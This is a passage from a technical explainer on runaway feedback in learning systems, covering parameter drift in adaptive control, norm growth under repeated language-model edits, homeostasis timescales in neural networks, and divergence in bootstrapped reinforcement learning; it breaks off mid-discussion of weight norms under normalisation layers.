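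Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, work through a small example. The controller has to hold a quantity y at zero, but y tends to grow at an unknown rate b. The controller pushes back with a fixed strength c, an adjustable strength s and a small cubic brake, while an outside disturbance d keeps nudging y:

dy/dt = by − (c + s)y − qy³ + d,

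ds/dt = Γy².

Any error, positive or negative, raises s, and nothing lowers it. Without a disturbance, y goes to zero and s stops rising. With a disturbance that swings between −2 and 2, y never stays at zero, so s keeps growing for as long as the system runs, even though the disturbance is limited in size. Engineers call this parameter drift.

The most popular remedy, known as σ-modification, is a leak:

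ds/dt = Γy² − σs.

Annaswamy and Fradkov note that corrections of this kind have a parallel in machine learning, where designers add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The proof of boundedness is another Lyapunov argument. Karafyllis and Krstic take V = ½y² + (s − b)²/(2Γ), which combines the error in y with the distance between s and b, and show that

dV/dt ≤ −min(c, σ)V + σb²/(2Γ) + d²/(2c).

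The last two terms have a fixed maximum, so V must fall whenever it is large enough. In the paper's example, b = 3, c = 1, Γ = 10 and σ = q = 0.5. With the disturbance between −2 and 2, V eventually drops to about 4.45 or less, which keeps s within about 9.4 of b.

But even with no disturbance, the leak prevents the controller from bringing y to zero. To hold y steady, s has to stay near 2. The leak constantly reduces s, and the only term that raises it, Γy², is zero when y is zero. The system therefore settles at y ≈ 0.31 or −0.31. Reducing σ to 0.05 shrinks this offset to 0.10 but raises the guaranteed limit on the distance between s and b from 9.4 to about 28. The designer cannot calculate the offset in advance because it depends on the unknown b.

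Karafyllis and Krstic prefer a different design, in which the controller adapts more slowly as the adjustable strength grows and stops adapting when the error is inside a "dead zone" around zero. If the dead zone covers errors with ½y² below ε, the error eventually comes down to √(2ε) or less, whatever the value of b. The designer can therefore choose the final accuracy, but the controller learns nothing from errors inside the zone.

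Varying the inputs enough to expose errors in every parameter can also prevent drift, without changing the update rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe results in which this variation, called persistent excitation, keeps the parameters bounded if it is large enough relative to the disturbance. However, the variation can conflict with the task. For example, an aircraft on a steady course gives its autopilot little information, but constant test manoeuvres would make the flight uncomfortable for passengers.

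### Long calm, then sudden errors

Without enough variation, an adaptive system can perform well for a long time and then produce large errors for a short period, a pattern known as bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with a controller that has to hold an output y at 1. Its two adjustable parameters determine g and h in

y(t+1) = g·y(t) + h.

The output rests at 1 whenever h = 1 − g. At rest, g = 0 with h = 1 produces the same output as g = −0.9 with h = 1.9. Because the output gives the controller no basis for choosing between such pairs, small disturbances can move the parameters from one pair to another without visible error.

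The pairs differ in how they respond to a disturbance. If g is −0.9, an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.001 in 20 steps. If g has drifted to −1.1, the same error swings back and forth and grows, reaching about 0.07 after 20 steps and more than 1 after 50. Once the swings are large, they provide useful information that the controller uses to readjust. The output then settles, and the drift can start again.

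Bounding the parameters prevents this only if every allowed setting is stable. A cap of 2 on the size of g would not have helped here. A leak can move a system towards instability. In the example from Karafyllis and Krstic, s drains whenever y is close to zero, and once s falls below 2, y starts to grow again. Good performance during a calm period is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are in a safe range.

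### Repeated edits to a language model

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found runaway weights in language models that had been edited many times. Model editing directly alters some of a model's weights to change a single fact, for example to change Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. No reward is involved, but each edit depends on the weights left by earlier edits, so the process forms a loop.

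The editing methods they studied treat one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a memory. A vector k represents the question, and multiplying it by W gives a second vector that represents the answer. To insert a new fact, the program searches for an answer vector that makes the model produce the desired text. It then changes W just enough for k to give that vector. In the simplest version of the method, the squared norm of W changes by

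‖W_new‖² − ‖W_old‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where v_old and v_new are the answer vectors before and after the edit. The norm grows whenever the new vector is longer than the old one.

Liu and colleagues measured both lengths over long series of edits. The squared lengths rose roughly linearly with the squared norm of W, more steeply for the new vectors. Larger weights therefore led to larger edits, which enlarged the weights further. Each edit multiplied the squared norm by roughly the same factor, slightly above 1, so the norm grew exponentially, as in the single-weight model with a gain above the leak.

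Some existing methods limit the size of each change to W. This slows the growth, but the answer vectors can still get longer as W grows. Liu and colleagues instead rescaled every new answer vector to a fixed length without changing its direction. They set the length by making 1,000 trial edits to the original model and averaging. This projects the vector that enters the weights onto a sphere, but does not project the weights themselves.

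They tested the change on Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using a sequence of 20,877 edits. They counted a model as collapsed when its score fell to 60 out of 100 or lower. The score combined success on the edited facts, success on rephrased questions and preservation of related facts.

| Editing method | Edits before collapse | With rescaled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
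| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse |

At the points where the original methods collapsed, rescaling raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 89.3%. The number of edits before collapse is the fairer measure, because the success rates were deliberately compared where the original methods fail. The gains were smaller on GPT-J, an older model, where rescaling raised the number of edits MEMIT could make before collapse from 1,600 to 3,200.

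Another test used a different sequence of 32,541 edits and ENCORE, a method that already penalises growth in the norm. By itself, the penalty delayed the runaway but did not break the feedback loop, and ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits, finishing with a score of 3.8. With rescaling, it finished at 63.5.

The theoretical bound is less certain than these results. Liu and colleagues calculate that the squared norm approaches a finite limit when the length of the new vectors is fixed, but they assume that the old vectors keep lengthening with W along the fitted line. Without that assumption, the equation above shows only that each edit raises the squared norm by at most a fixed amount, provided k does not become too short. The norm then cannot grow exponentially, but it could still grow as the square root of the number of edits.

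Rescaling did little harm to individual edits. Across 1,000 edits, each made to a fresh model, the average score rose slightly, from 88.5 to 89.2 for MEMIT and from 88.0 to 89.4 for AlphaEdit. Among the quarter of edits that rescaling shortened most, MEMIT's score fell from 93.0 to 91.8, mainly because the model did worse on rephrased questions. Varying the rescaled length between 4.6 and 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

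Rescaling to a fixed length worked less well when the hardest edits came first. MEMIT with rescaling scored 68.6 after 1,000 edits in that order, compared with 80.3 in the usual order.

Controlling the norm also did not preserve all of the model's other knowledge. Before any editing, Llama3-8B ranked the correct answer above the alternative on about 90% of questions about related subjects. After all 20,877 edits, AlphaEdit with rescaling succeeded on 98% of the edited facts but ranked the correct answer higher on only 60% of the related questions, compared with 50% without rescaling.

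## How fast must a stabilising term act?

Projection and Oja's rule correct the weights in the same step that changes them. Biologists have measured much slower corrections in real neurons. If a chemical change disturbs cultured neurons that normally fire five times a second, they return to that rate over the next 24 hours. Each neuron multiplies the weights of all its incoming connections by the same factor, such as 0.78. This is called synaptic scaling, and it is a form of homeostasis, which covers any process that returns a body or cell to its normal state.

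Simulated networks with Hebbian learning stay stable only if the stabilising correction takes seconds or minutes, but homeostasis in real neurons usually takes hours or days. Zenke and Gerstner (2017) describe this mismatch in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*.

Many models avoid the problem by design. Chistiakova and colleagues point out that most of them normalise the weights inside the learning rule, so the correction runs as fast as the learning. In one of the exceptions that Zenke and Gerstner review, Jedlicka and colleagues fitted a sliding threshold to recordings from the hippocampal region and got a time scale of about 12 seconds. Toyoizumi and colleagues found that a fast threshold kept their model stable but matched the data poorly, while a slow one made it unstable. They instead chose a rule in which strengthening and weakening level off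 by themselves, and added slow homeostasis only to match the data.

### The condition

Two equations show why speed matters. Let x be the distance of the weights from their resting value, and h the correction:

τw · dx/dt = x − h,

τh · dh/dt = kx − h.

Without a correction, x grows about 2.7-fold in every period τw. The correction moves towards k times the deviation, and covers about 63% of the remaining distance in a period τh. So k measures how strong the correction is, and τh how slow. Eliminating h leaves one equation:

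τwτh · d²x/dt² + (τw − τh) · dx/dt + (k − 1)x = 0.

This also describes a mass on a spring, with stiffness k − 1 and friction τw − τh. The stiffness must be positive to pull the deviation back, so k must exceed 1. The friction must also be positive to keep the swings from growing, so τh must be shorter than τw. The friction does not depend on k, so a stronger correction cannot make up for one that acts too slowly.

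Take τw as ten minutes.

| Correction time τh | Strength k | Small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | doubles every 6.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0.8 | doubles every 23 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 | swings that halve every 14 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 2 | swings that double every 28 minutes |
| 1 day | 2 | doubles every 7 minutes |
| 1 day | 100 | swings that double every 14 minutes |
| 1 day | 10,000 | swings that double every 14 minutes |

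If the correction takes a day, no value of k is large enough to stabilise the loop. Raising k from 100 to 10,000 shortens each swing from about 95 minutes to 8, but the swings grow just as fast.

Near its resting point, the one-weight version of the BCM rule from the previous section reduces to this model's two equations with k = 2, because the threshold follows the square of the output. This version is therefore stable only if the threshold adapts faster than the weight, which explains the oscillations that Yger and Gilson found. In *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017) made the threshold about 11% slower than the weight and got unstable oscillations.

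They illustrate the same limit with a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart sideways. The controller receives a running average of the pole's angle and speed. When the average covers about 10 milliseconds, the pole stays upright. At 200 milliseconds it swings back and forth, and at 300 it falls.

The equations apply only to small deviations. A cap on each weight would keep the weights finite even if the correction were late, but the weights could swing between their limits or stick at them.

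### A network of 25,000 neurons

In a network the limit can be much stricter than τh < τw. In *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013) simulated 25,000 neurons that fired about three times a second and got over 90% of their input from one another. The connections between excitatory neurons followed triplet STDP. The rule used a running average of each neuron's firing rate and weakened connections more strongly when that average rose above three spikes a second. The researchers varied the averaging time and ran each network for up to 24 simulated hours. They classed a network as unstable if it fell silent or its average rate passed 60 spikes a second.

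With a plasticity time scale of 476 seconds, the network developed runaway activity once the averaging time exceeded about 25 seconds, and tended to fall silent when it was below 3 seconds. At a lower learning rate, with a plasticity time scale of 2,975 seconds, the upper limit was 167 seconds, close to the theoretical prediction of 171 seconds. In both cases, the correction had to be roughly 18 times as fast as the plasticity.

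The extra factor comes from the connections among the neurons. Strengthening every excitatory connection by 1% raises the firing rate by about 22%, according to the formula that Zenke and colleagues fitted to their network. A small change in the weights therefore produces a large change in the activity that drives further learning.

Adding weight decay with a time constant of one hour barely helps, raising the predicted limit from 171 seconds to about 179. Synaptic scaling also needed a fast running average, and the scaling itself had to be about as fast as the plasticity. Even just below the limit, a modest disturbance can set off a runaway.

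These numbers depend on the model. Zenke and Gerstner think any published limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not by 100. If a limit of three minutes were ten times too short, the correct limit would still be only half an hour.

### What a fast correction costs

Zenke and Gerstner conclude that the brain must have additional, rapid processes that stabilise learning. Speeding up homeostasis would not work, because neurons carry information by departing from their average firing rate. A correction that restored the average within about 2 seconds would preserve the response to a half-second stimulus but suppress the response to one that lasted more than 5 seconds.

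A fast stabilising term could erase what a neuron had learned. In one simulation, a neuron had 40 inputs that sometimes fired rapidly and 400 that always fired slowly. When the sliding threshold took an hour to adapt, all the weights went to their limits. When it took 10 seconds, the firing rate stayed under control, but the 40 active inputs ended up with weaker connections than the other 400.

Their alternative is to enforce a range instead of a single target. One rapid process weakens connections, including inactive ones, when the neuron fires very fast. Another slightly strengthens connections whose inputs fire while the neuron itself is nearly silent. Between these limits, Hebbian growth remains unstable, so the neuron moves to either a strong or a weak response and stays there. In their simulations, a neuron that had learned to respond strongly to the 40 inputs kept doing so, and a large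 network formed and recalled memories of four patterns. Slow homeostasis could then serve another purpose, such as reviving neurons that never fire.

The proposal relies on processes whose biology is still uncertain. Zenke and Gerstner describe the strengthening at low activity as hypothetical. Experiments have found rapid weakening of inactive connections, but according to *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning*, the biological basis of such effects is still largely unknown.

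### Relaxing the speed limit

A rapid process can cancel part of the growth and leave the rest to a slower correction. Suppose the rapid process acts immediately and leaves a fraction a of the growth, so that τw · dx/dt = ax − h. The slow correction then has to satisfy τh < τw/a and k > a. If the rapid process cancels 90% of the growth, the limit on τh is ten times as long as it would be without that process. If the growth has a time constant of ten minutes and the slow correction has one of a day, the rapid process has to cancel more than 99.3% of the growth.

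Naumann and Sprekeler (2020), in *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity*, propose a candidate stabilising term. When inhibitory neurons are very active, some of the chemical they release spills over to nearby excitatory connections and reduces the signal they transmit. This effect takes a few hundred milliseconds and is reversible. In their simulated network, inhibitory activity scaled down all the connections between excitatory neurons by a common factor, while the BCM rule changed the underlying weights over about a minute.

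Without this mechanism, homeostasis had to act within about 5 seconds. Adding it raised the limit more than tenfold, to roughly the time scale of the plasticity itself. Beyond the limit, individual neurons fluctuated widely, but the average firing rate stayed low. The mechanism restrains only the effect of the weights, so the average rate levels off even if the connections themselves grow arbitrarily strong.

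Naumann and Sprekeler note that plasticity in brain slices takes about 50 minutes by one estimate, so homeostasis that took almost an hour might be fast enough. That closes much of the gap between the required and observed speeds, but *Neuroplasticity and Nervous System Recovery* gives a time scale of "within hours" even when experimenters trigger homeostasis rapidly by manipulating the connections directly.

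Alternatively, real neurons may learn more slowly than the models assume. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli point out that most estimates of learning speed come from brain slices, where chemical signals that normally restrict learning may be missing. Dopamine, for instance, could act as a gate that keeps plasticity off most of the time. If the gate is open for a fraction p of the time, in short bursts, the average growth time becomes τw/p. If growth takes ten minutes and correction takes a day, the gate could be open for at most ten minutes a day in total. That might suit parts of the cortex that change over days, but the hippocampus has to record single events quickly.

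Wilmes and Clopath (2023), in *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, measured this trade-off in a network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons. Activity exploded with a homeostatic time constant of 30 seconds but remained stable with one of 10 seconds. Lowering the learning rate, making the neurons less excitable and increasing inhibition each allowed slower homeostasis but reduced learning.

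Each excitatory neuron in the model had a cell body and a dendrite, a branch that receives many of the neuron's inputs. Doubling the learning rate only in the dendrites reduced stability less than doubling it near the cell bodies, and changed the dendritic weights more. The advantage shrank when Wilmes and Clopath coupled the dendrite and cell body more tightly. Restricting the extra plasticity to a quarter of the neurons also helped.

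### Work since 2025

Recent models still rely on corrections much faster than measured homeostasis. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which models the visual cortex, acknowledges that biological homeostasis takes hours or days, but keeps its network stable with weight normalisation and adaptive firing thresholds. In *Uncovering potential effects of spontaneous waves on synaptic development* (2025), the optional "slow" homeostasis returns each neuron's total weight to its starting value over 2.5 seconds, and the model also has a fast firing-rate detector.

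Homeostasis may not always push in the right direction. In *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025) treated slices of mouse brain for three days with a drug that blocks excitatory signals. They then counted dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many excitatory connections form. A low dose increased spine density, as a compensating process should, but a high dose that blocked nearly all the signals reduced it.

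Lu and colleagues then simulated 12,500 neurons that gained or lost connections by a similar rule. About half of the excitatory neurons fell silent and lost their connections, until the researchers added a temporary current to help the network develop. Synaptic scaling could also reactivate silenced neurons by strengthening the input they still received. The researchers did not test whether either process could keep up with Hebbian growth. In the two-equation model, a correction with the wrong sign has a negative k, and making it faster does not help.

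*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) cites evidence that firing rates recover after prolonged sensory deprivation, but notes that researchers largely don't know whether the target values stay the same in disease.

### Late corrections in engineered loops

The same limit applies to an artificial system whose designers measure it perfectly but receive the results late. Suppose that a deviation grows by 2% a step, and that the correction at each step removes a fraction c of the deviation as it stood d steps earlier:

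x(t+1) = 1.02x(t) − c · x(t−d).

| Delay d | Values of c that work |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2% to 202% |
| 10 steps | 2% to about 14% |
| 30 steps | 2% to about 4% |
| 50 steps or more | none |

A correction below 2% is too weak to offset the growth, and one above the upper limit overshoots. The two limits meet at a delay of 50 steps, which is one divided by the growth per step. At that delay or longer, no correction strength works, even though each measurement was correct when taken.

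Designers can allow a longer delay by lowering the learning rate, which slows the loop's growth. At 1% growth per step, a correction can work with any delay under 100 steps, but the lower rate also slows useful learning. Designers can instead pause updates until each result arrives, a form of gating that slows learning in a similar way.

A third option is to combine a fast, crude limit with a slower, more accurate check. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) takes up this idea for artificial networks, on the grounds that earlier designs copied homeostasis at only one time scale. But the fast limit helps only with the quantity it measures. If a projection controls the weight norm but only an occasional outside test reveals wrong answers, the relevant delay for those errors is the time between tests.

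## What happens when a system learns from its own predictions of reward?

A learning system that can predict its reward can learn before the reward arrives. A chess program, for example, can estimate its chance of winning after each move and learn from how the estimate changes. This speeds up learning, but it also adds a feedback loop, even when the reward itself is external. The weights produce the predictions and then change to fit them.

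### Values and bootstrapping

The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

v = average of (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly future rewards lose importance. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

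Suppose the system moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward R. It now has a slightly better estimate of the value of s, namely R + γv(s′), because one step of the future has become known. It uses this as a target and moves v(s) towards it. The target contains another of the system's own predictions, v(s′), and researchers call this bootstrapping. With η again for the learning rate, the update to a weight w is

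Δw = η[R + γv(s′) − v(s)] × ∂v(s)/∂w,

where the last factor measures how much the weight affects the prediction for s.

Bootstrapping is safe if the system keeps a table with a separate entry for each state. For example, if a state always leads back to itself and never gives a reward, its entry v changes by η(γv − v) at each update. This is the single-weight model with a gain of γ and a leak of 1. Since γ is below 1, a wrong prediction decays to zero.

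### Two states and one weight

A table is impractical for large problems. A video game, for example, has too many possible screens to list, so a system computes its predictions from a limited set of weights shared by all states. This is called function approximation. Because of the sharing, learning about one state also changes the predictions for others.

In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave an example of how learning from one's own predictions can go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain the problem. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The system has one weight, w, and predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so both predictions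 would be exactly right if w were zero.

After a step from state 1 to state 2, the update is

Δw = η(γ · 2w − w) = η(2γ − 1)w.

The gain is now 2γ and the leak is still 1, so the weight grows whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, it grows 8% a step, or about 2,200-fold in 100 steps. A system that started at w = 1 would then predict rewards of about 2,200 and 4,400, even though the actual reward is always zero.

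In the first step, the prediction for state 1 is 1 and its target is 1.8, so the update raises w to 1.08. This raises the prediction for state 1 to 1.08, but it also raises the prediction for state 2, which moves the target up to 1.944. The gap between prediction and target therefore grows from 0.8 to 0.864.

Updates to state 2 shrink the weight instead. Each one changes w by −4η(1 − γ)w, a 4% fall in this example, so about two of them undo one update to state 1. A system that learns from every step it takes would spend nearly all its time in state 2, so its weight would shrink to zero. If it learns from the two states equally often, the weight grows whenever γ is above 5/6 (for small learning rates). At γ = 0.99, it takes about 24 updates to state 2 to undo one update to state 1.

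A more flexible set of predictions can keep this example from diverging. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second weight u and predicted w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When they updated both states equally often, the predictions rose sharply at first, then settled at zero. The second weight lets the system change the ratio between its two predictions, which was fixed at 2 before. In the equations for γ = 0.9, u rises until the ratio falls to about 1.3, after which w shrinks.

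### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto coined the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. A system learns off-policy when its training data come from a different way of acting than the one whose value it estimates. Updating only state 1 is an extreme case, since no way of acting could visit state 1 repeatedly and never stay in state 2.

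Removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data stops the growth in the two-state example. With a table that stores a separate prediction for each state, raising the prediction for state 1 doesn't change the target. Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual reward, which is zero whatever the weight. With on-policy data, state 2 gets more updates than state 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two early cases. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, succeeded by combining bootstrapping with function approximation while learning on-policy, from games it played against itself. Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample added off-policy data, and its weights grew without bound. The survey concludes that any two of these three are safe together, but that claim is too strong for neural networks. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a bootstrapped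 update to a deep network is not formally a contraction, so it is not guaranteed to shrink errors.

A system with one weight and two states is enough to produce the danger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the danger does not come from the size or complexity of modern networks.

### Lowering the gain

Engineers have several ways to weaken the loop, and the two-state example shows how differently they work.

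A target network is a copy of the weights that the system uses only to compute targets and refreshes occasionally. While the copy stays at w̄, the update is η(2γw̄ − w), so w approaches 2γw̄. Each refresh then raises the copy to the new w. With γ = 0.9, the weight can grow at most 1.8-fold between refreshes, however many updates occur, so the copy slows the runaway but does not reverse it.

Longer returns do change the direction. The system can add up the rewards from n steps and bootstrap from the state it has reached by then, instead of bootstrapping after one step. This reduces the gain in the example from 2γ to 2γⁿ, which is below 1 from n = 7 when γ = 0.9 and from n = 69 when γ = 0.99. Longer returns are also noisier, because a sum of many actual rewards varies more from one attempt to the next than a single reward does.

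Weight decay raises the leak, and has to exceed 2γ − 1 to work.

| Method, at γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 | Weight after 1,000 updates to state 1, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Plain bootstrapping | about 3 × 10³³ |
| Target network, refreshed every 100 updates | about 360 |
| Seven-step returns | about 0.013 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | about 7 × 10¹² |
| Weight decay of 0.9 | about 0.00004 |

Decay does no harm here because the right weight happens to be zero. Elsewhere it distorts the predictions, just as it biased the weights in earlier examples. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn (2024) describes a result in which strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives this kind of learning a single resting point, close to the one that learning without the penalty is meant to reach. But in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn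 (2026) caution that the penalty changes the problem being solved, and that it is not yet clear how well the resulting policies perform. They also cite a proof that combining a target network with truncation, which caps the predictions, eliminates divergence.

Baird proposed a different update, the residual-gradient method, which reduces the squared gap between prediction and target while accounting for how both depend on the weights. The standard rule treats the target as fixed. In the two-state example, Baird's method gives Δw = −η(2γ − 1)²w, so the weight shrinks by 6.4% a step. Its drawback is that, according to the economics survey, it converges to a different solution from the standard rule.

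### What happened in Atari games

If the triad is so dangerous, it is odd that one of the best-known successes in reinforcement learning contains all of it. The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play many Atari video games in 2015. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each state, and its target is

R + γ × (the highest predicted value of any action in the next state).

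It also uses experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Many of those steps come from earlier versions of the policy, so the learning is off-policy.

In 2018, Van Hasselt and colleagues examined how often such agents' value estimates diverge. They tried 336 combinations of settings on each of 57 Atari games, with three replications, for more than 57,000 runs. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate above that limit soft divergence.

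This happened in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, which has no target network. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100 later, much as they did in the two-state example with a second weight. No run produced a number too large for the computer to handle. But each run covered only about 20 million frames of play, and a finite run cannot show that the estimates would have stayed bounded forever.

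Part of the inflation came from taking the highest prediction. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is then 0.5 on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. Usually, the current network is used for the choice and the slowly changing copy for the value. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested the reverse, called "inverse double" Q-learning.

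Inverse double Q-learning soft-diverged in 33% of runs, and ordinary double Q-learning in about 10%. Both reduce overestimation, but only the ordinary form bootstraps from the slow copy, so the difference is evidence that target networks help. The gap between 61% and 33% is similar evidence that reducing overestimation helps.

The researchers also varied each part of the triad.

| Change | Plain Q-learning runs with estimates above 100 |
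|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | fell from 94% to 21% |
| More frequent replay of surprising steps | rose from 52% to 77% |
| Larger network | rose from 53% to 67% |

The effect of longer returns is striking, because at γ = 0.99, using ten steps instead of one reduces the multiplier on the bootstrapped prediction only from 0.99 to 0.90. Bigger networks gave less stable estimates, although the researchers had expected them to behave more like a table, with less interference between states. The bigger networks still played better.

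Runs with impossible value estimates tended to score poorly. But some plain Q-learning agents predicted values of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the errors roughly preserved the ranking of actions.

Later accounts agree that these remedies made the problem manageable but did not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes DQN's success to replay and target networks, which kept learning stable enough in practice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that overestimation alone cannot explain the instability. It identifies three mechanisms that worsen one another: biased targets, choices that are sensitive to small errors in the estimates, and weights that become unbalanced during training. The imbalance is worst when the system trains many times on each new piece of experience.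 The paper concludes that designers need to control all three mechanisms together.

### A bound that comes from exploration

In linear Q-learning, each prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. Meyn recently proved that the weights stay bounded without a target network, projection or decay, provided that the system explores in the right way.

The exploration policy takes a completely random action with a small probability ε. Otherwise it picks actions by softmax, so that an action with predicted value q gets a probability proportional to exp(κq). The number κ determines how strongly the system favours the best-looking action, and the policy sets it by the weight norm:

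κ = κ₀/‖w‖ when ‖w‖ is at least 1, and κ = κ₀ otherwise.

1/κ, which physicists would call a temperature, rises as the weights grow. Doubling a large set of weights doubles every predicted value but halves κ, so the system behaves exactly as before.

The proof uses the same fact that made on-policy learning safe in the two-state example. If the system always takes the action it rates highest, then over a long run it also updates every state it arrives in, so the mean square of the predictions in its targets is no larger than that of the predictions it corrects. Discounting then keeps the gain at or below γ, which is less than the leak of 1.

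Random actions weaken this argument. The target assumes that the system will take the best-looking action next, and if it does something else, the prediction it has just used goes uncorrected. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, an earlier version of the work, calculates that the net growth rate is at most proportional to

−(1 − γ) + γ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

This is negative if ε is below (1 − γ)²/[(1 − γ)² + γ²]. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.2%, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.01%, or one random action in 10,000.

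That leaves the rewards, which also push on the weights but do not grow with them. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, summarise the balance in one inequality. If h(w) is the average update at weights w, then

w · h(w) ≤ −β‖w‖² + C‖w‖

for some positive constants β and C. The right-hand side is negative whenever the norm exceeds C/β, so large weights shrink on average. This is the Lyapunov argument for weight decay again, except that the pull towards zero comes from the data and not from an added leak.

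The changing temperature makes this manageable. Because κ is tied to the weight norm, only the direction of a large weight vector affects the policy, so the policy changes smoothly. If κ were fixed, the system's choices would become more abrupt as the weights grew, and a tiny change in the weights could switch it to different actions, and so to different states and updates.

The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, a large enough κ₀, and a learning rate that shrinks over time. The features must not duplicate one another, and a system acting at random must keep returning to the same set of states, whatever state it starts in. Under similar conditions, Liu and colleagues proved that the average squared norm of the weights is at most a constant plus a term that depends on the starting weights and fades over time at a rate they derived.

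In ten runs of 1,500 steps on Baird's counterexample with γ = 0.99, the method kept the weights bounded. These runs used a constant learning rate and ε = 0.1, about a thousand times the limit in Meyn's earlier proof. The method can therefore work far outside the conditions that guarantee boundedness. However, when Meyn set ε to 0.5 on a version of the same problem, the predictions converged at γ = 0.95 but diverged at γ = 0.99. Smaller values of ε restored stability.

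### Bounded but wrong

The theorems show that the weights stay bounded, but the bound can be large. The constant in the result by Liu and colleagues includes the fourth power of the number of state-action pairs, so doubling that number can multiply the bound by sixteen. The theorems also do not guarantee that the weights will settle or that the predictions will be right. Liu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values, but for the linear version they prove only convergence to a bounded set.

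Mehta and Meyn built a small example in which the weights can settle on the wrong values inside that set. It has two states, two actions and two weights, and the system learns to predict costs. The first weight multiplies the correct predictions, and the second multiplies the correct predictions for a different problem, so weights of 1 and 0 are exactly right. But with κ₀ = 20 and ε = 0.001, the learning rule has a second stable resting point, at about 0.01 and 0.99. Mehta and Meyn ran the system 500 times from a starting point between the two, and roughly half the runs ended at each.

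Solving the example's equations gives a total discounted cost from the first state of 2.92 for the best policy and 6.56 for the policy at the second resting point. At that resting point, the system predicts the cost of its own policy almost perfectly but overestimates the cost of the action it avoids in the first state. It predicts about 8.6, whereas the true cost of taking that action once and then carrying on as before is 5.1. Because the system almost never tries the action, the few steps that contradict the prediction barely affect the weights.

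If the system in this example acts entirely at random, the second resting point disappears and the weights approach the correct ones from any start. In Baird's example, by contrast, too much random action makes the weights diverge. So the near-greedy exploration that keeps the weights bounded can also leave a system's mistakes undetected. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why random exploration succeeds in their case.

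Mehta and Meyn prove that a system with a single weight will settle at one of a finite number of resting points, if it explores as the theorem requires. With two weights, endless cycling remains possible, and with more weights the behaviour can be more complicated. If the exploration policy ignores the predictions, even a one-weight system may have no resting point, or its weight may run off to minus infinity from some starting points. Baird's residual-gradient method also has two resting points in the two-weight example, so it doesn't solve the problem of multiple answers.

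A better learning rule might not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when a weighted sum of the given features can represent the correct values exactly, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Mehta and Meyn advise training the system many times, measuring the actual cost of each resulting policy, and keeping the best one. The best policy cannot be chosen from the predictions alone, because in the two-weight example both resting points accurately predict the cost of their own policies.

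## What do weight norms do in large networks trained by reward?

In the two-state example, the predictions grew as the weight grew. This need not happen in many large networks, because they have normalisation layers, which rescale the signals from a group of weights to a standard size. If all the weights in the group double, the signals double too, but the layer scales them back and the network's output stays the same. The weight norm can therefore grow throughout training without directly changing what the network does.

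### Why the norm grows

Weights that come before a normalisation layer are scale-invariant, meaning that their overall size does not affect the output. Their norm grows for a geometric reason, whatever the reward. Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Lengthening or shortening scale-invariant weights changes nothing, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and every step is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem,

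‖w_new‖² = ‖w_old‖² + η²‖gradient‖².

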